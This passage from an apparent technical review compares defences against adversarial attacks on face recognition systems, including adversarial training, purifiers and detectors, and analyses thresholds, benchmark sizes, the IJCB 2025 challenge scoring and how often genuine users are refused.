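Normal curves fitted to PGD-Arc's two published thresholds suggest that at a threshold of 0.36 it would accept about 84% of genuine pairs, but also 7% of impostors. A shared threshold could therefore account for up to 45 points of the 57-point gap between the two studies. The remaining 12 would need another explanation, such as the milder training.

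The choice of test pairs explains much less. More than half of the genuine pairs in the FaceGuard test show George W. Bush, who may be unusually easy to recognise. But even if the retrained network accepted all his pairs, it must have accepted 91.5% of the others to reach 96.42% overall.

### Why the same defence looks weakest and strongest under attack

Adversarial training came last in the FaceGuard comparison, but Yang and colleagues found it the most robust defence they tested. Part of this contradiction arises because the two studies measured protection differently. FaceGuard measured TAR under attack, which can hardly exceed TAR without an attack, so the adversarially trained PGD-Arc would score at most about 39% even if every attack failed. Undefended ArcFace scored 34.27%. In RobFR, Yang and colleagues instead counted how many pixel steps an attacker needed at a lenient threshold,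 where adversarial training does far better.

RobFR and FaceGuard also tested different attacks. RobFR's attacks made small changes to pixel values, as the training had. FaceGuard's test included faces with warped shapes and edited attributes, which training on small pixel changes doesn't prepare a network for. That test also left out impersonation, where adversarial training has shown a clearer benefit.

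None of this explains how badly the retrained network did on the two mildest attacks, warping and attribute edits. Its average of 11.23% over six attacks adds up to about 67 points. Even if all of those points came from the two mildest attacks, the network accepted an average of only 34% of genuine pairs under them. Ordinary ArcFace accepted 68% and 70%, so the retrained network did at most half as well on photographs that the attacker had designed to fool a different network.

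Deb and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training restricting ArcFace's feature space. That may be true of the network they trained, but it doesn't seem true of adversarial training in general. When Kang and colleagues distorted the faces in LFW, the accuracy of an ArcFace network with PGD training fell by 3.5 points, from 87.1% to 83.6%, while that of an ordinary ArcFace network fell by 5.3 points. The distortions were random, not attacks, but the result makes it doubtful that adversarial training itself leaves a network unable to recognize warped faces. The FaceGuard figure more likely reflects a poorly trained baseline or a threshold that did not suit it.

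Neither study is a fair general test of the method. FaceGuard's comparison probably understates the protection from adversarial training, and the RobFR networks show its harm to genuine users under harsh conditions, with a large perturbation budget and a small training set.

### How many impostor pairs a threshold needs

A FAR of 0.1% on LFW's standard pairs rests on only three impostor pairs, so a different sample of strangers would move the threshold.

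The effect is large for PGD-Arc. On the fitted curves, correcting for this sampling error could put the TAR anywhere from about 29% to 53%, so the 61,120 refusals could be anywhere from about 47,000 to 71,000.

The relative random error in a FAR shrinks with the square root of the number of impostor pairs above the threshold. The typical error is 58% with three such pairs and 10% with a hundred. The table shows how many pairs each benchmark provides.

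| Benchmark | Impostor pairs | Above the threshold at 0.1% FAR | At 0.01% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, standard pairs | 3,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| IJCB 2025 challenge | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| IJB-B | 8 million | 8,000 | 800 | 8 |
| LFW, all possible pairs | 87 million | 87,000 | 8,700 | 87 |

Using all possible LFW pairs, as Deb and colleagues did, is an easy improvement, but the result is less precise than the number of pairs suggests. The 87 million pairs reuse 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, so one blurred picture that resembles many others can produce thousands of false accepts.

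Larger benchmarks such as IJB-B and its successor IJB-C also include harder photographs. They let researchers report TAR at a false accept rate of 0.01% or 0.001% with a reasonably steady threshold, which LFW's standard pairs don't allow.

Limited computing power is a poor excuse for leaving out a large clean test. *StyleAT* used only 372 genuine pairs because running every attack takes roughly a day of graphics-processor time per network, and it names IJB-C as a possible next step for people with more computing power. But generating the attacks takes most of that time. A clean test needs only one pass through the network for each photograph, so researchers could easily test a defence on 372 attacked pairs and measure its clean TAR on millions of unattacked ones. On *StyleAT*'s 216 LFW pairs, each refused pair adds 463 refusals per 100,000 attempts to the measured rate.

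### Stricter settings than 0.1%

A FAR of 0.1% is lenient compared with the rates of one in a million and one in 100,000 that NIST used for its 2020 rankings. None of the defences in the comparison has a published TAR at either rate.

Extrapolating the fitted curves to a false accept rate of one in a million gives a TAR of about 5% for PGD-Arc and 55% for the network with guaranteed robustness. These figures are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and normal curves are least reliable in their tails. TAR would almost certainly fall, though, because a stricter threshold can only refuse more people.

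On LFW, FaceGuard's detector sends about 99.7% of genuine photographs to ArcFace unchanged, so FaceGuard can add at most about 300 refusals per 100,000 genuine attempts at any match threshold. A retrained network or a purifier that cleans every photograph has no such limit.

### What each extra refusal buys

An operator can move the threshold to get more protection, but the system will then refuse more genuine users. Wang and colleagues tested six settings of IWMF-Diff with the same ArcFace network across several experiments. Together, the results show how many genuine users the system refuses at each level of protection against SGADV, an impersonation attack by someone who doesn't know about the purifier.

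| Genuine refusals per 100,000 | Impersonations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 320 | 36.2% |
| 720 | 18.6% |
| 1,440 | 8.6% |
| 2,600 | 4.2% |
| 3,220 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% |

Over most of the table, doubling the refusals roughly halves the attacker's success rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such attacks for every 100,000 genuine attempts. Moving from the top row to the bottom then adds 4,680 refusals and stops between three and four more attacks, or about 1,300 added refusals for each attack stopped. A bank might accept that for large transfers, but few phone makers would for unlocking a screen.

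The trade-off also depends on attackers never finding out about the purifier. If they do, it provides much less protection but affects genuine users just as much.

### The 2025 challenge and what its scores rewarded

Tremoço and colleagues describe a competition, part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) 2025, that gave a rare chance to compare defences on the same photographs. Teams in the detection track had to tell attacked photographs from clean ones, while those in the resilience track had to build a face recognition system that kept working under attack.

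The organisers gave the teams training photographs from CelebA and LFW, with examples of ten attacks. The hidden test set contained 44,000 dodging and 220,000 impersonation attempts. Some attacks used an ordinary ArcFace network as a substitute for the unknown systems. Others simply damaged the picture by adding a grid of black lines or changing the most significant bits of the pixel values. The results cover five teams.

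Each entry's detection score was the sum of its ranks on four measures: attacks missed, clean photographs flagged, and two summary measures of accuracy. Lower scores were better.

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photographs flagged | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 13 |
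| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 16 |

Scoring detectors by adding their ranks hides how many genuine users each would cause a system to turn away. BioLab-1 and Team-Roma tied on 12 points, but a system that rejected every flagged photograph would turn away about 17,000 of every 100,000 genuine users with BioLab-1 and 430 with Team-Roma. SaeidUCC ranked first on clean photographs because it never flagged anything. Sending flagged photographs to a purifier instead of rejecting them, as in FaceGuard, would probably lead to far fewer refusals.

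For resilience, the score was

$$\text{robustness}=(1-\text{EER})\,(1-\text{ASR}),$$

where EER is the equal error rate under attack and ASR is the share of attacks that succeeded. Team-Roma's blurring system won with 0.5123. The two entries that restored photographs scored 0.4239 and 0.4193, and SaeidUCC's adversarially trained network scored 0.2393.

This formula did not include performance on clean photographs, though a system that fails on clean pairs will usually have a high EER under attack too. The organisers published a clean EER for each system, and credit Team-Roma's win partly to its having the lowest one. SaeidUCC's clean EER was 39.24%, so at the equal-error threshold its system would get about four in ten clean pairs wrong.

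A system that tossed a coin for every pair would have an EER and an ASR of 50%, and a score of 0.25. That is better than SaeidUCC's overall score. It is also better than all four systems' scores on the attack that changes the most significant bits, and three of the four on the grid of lines. SaeidUCC's near-random network had the best score on the grid, 0.264. Because the formula rewards guessing this well, an operator can't use the score to choose which system to install.

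With 100,000 impostor pairs, the organisers could have measured clean TAR at a FAR of 0.1% quite precisely. If they had also scored on it, the ranking would have reflected how often genuine users are accepted.

### Ordinary bad photographs

Working systems also have to cope with fog, dim light and dirty lenses. Kang and colleagues tested networks on LFW photographs damaged in twenty ways. The table gives the accuracy of three networks trained with the plain softmax loss on these tests, where guessing would score 50%.

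| Condition | Ordinary | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99.5% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| JPEG compression | 99.0% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 87.7% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.8% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Covered areas | 94.1% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| Low contrast | 89.9% | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| Average of all twenty | 91.2% | 78.6% | 80.6% |

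Adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to blur and compression, which remove fine detail. Blur lowered the PGD network's score by 7 points, compared with 12 for the ordinary network. But fog lowered the PGD network's score by 33 points, compared with only 9 for the ordinary one. This may be because adversarial training makes a network rely on strong differences instead of faint ones, and fog makes every difference faint. The PGD network did little better than chance in fog, so it is a poor choice for an outdoor gate.

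Filters barely reduced accuracy here. With JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction or random resizing in front of the ordinary network, average accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 91.2%.

Kang and colleagues also tried repairing the photographs with GFPGAN and a similar restorer, CodeFormer. For an ArcFace network, GFPGAN added 21 points on photographs with scattered black and white pixels, and CodeFormer added 22. On out-of-focus photographs, GFPGAN lowered the score by 4 points and CodeFormer by 6. Like diffusion purifiers, restorers may fill in detail that is not the person's own. An operator could gain by restoring only noisy photographs, which is another reason to check a photograph before changing it.

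In one of the undamaged results, Kang and colleagues measured 94.9% accuracy for TRADES with the ArcFace loss, the best of their seven adversarially trained networks. The rates that Kim and colleagues published give an accuracy of only 71.5% for the same combination. The two teams' accuracies agree to within two points for the other three combinations of training and loss that both tested. One team probably used a faulty copy of the TRADES-Arc network or prepared its photographs wrongly, so TRADES and the ArcFace margin may work well together. Under the equal-width normal model, an accuracy of 94.9% corresponds to a TAR of about 57% at a FAR of 0.1%. That is better than any of the four measured values, but it would still mean about 43,000 refusals per 100,000 genuine attempts.

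Some users are rejected before the defence runs. In simulated snow, three commercial services rejected between 13% and 24% of the photographs, often because they found no face. These rejections are in addition to those counted in the TAR figures.

### Who gets refused

Each TAR in the comparison is an average over everyone in the test set, so it does not show whether some people are refused much more often than others. If a tenth of users fail three times as often as the rest, an overall TAR of 96.42% means that the system refuses that group in about 9% of attempts and everyone else in about 3%. The TAR would be the same if everyone failed equally often.

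A defence that shifts impostor scores may widen existing differences in false match rates between demographic groups. NIST found that these rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex, so a single threshold can give different groups different FARs. Strong JPEG compression also increased false matches most for people with darker skin.

The fog and low-contrast results suggest how adversarial training could add to this. If a gate's camera underexposes darker skin, those photographs have less contrast, and the retrained networks came close to guessing on low-contrast images. Testing this hypothesis would take a benchmark with demographic labels and enough impostor pairs to set a threshold within each group. Measuring a FAR of 0.1% with a typical relative error of 10% would take about 100,000 impostor pairs per group, as many as the whole IJCB challenge had.
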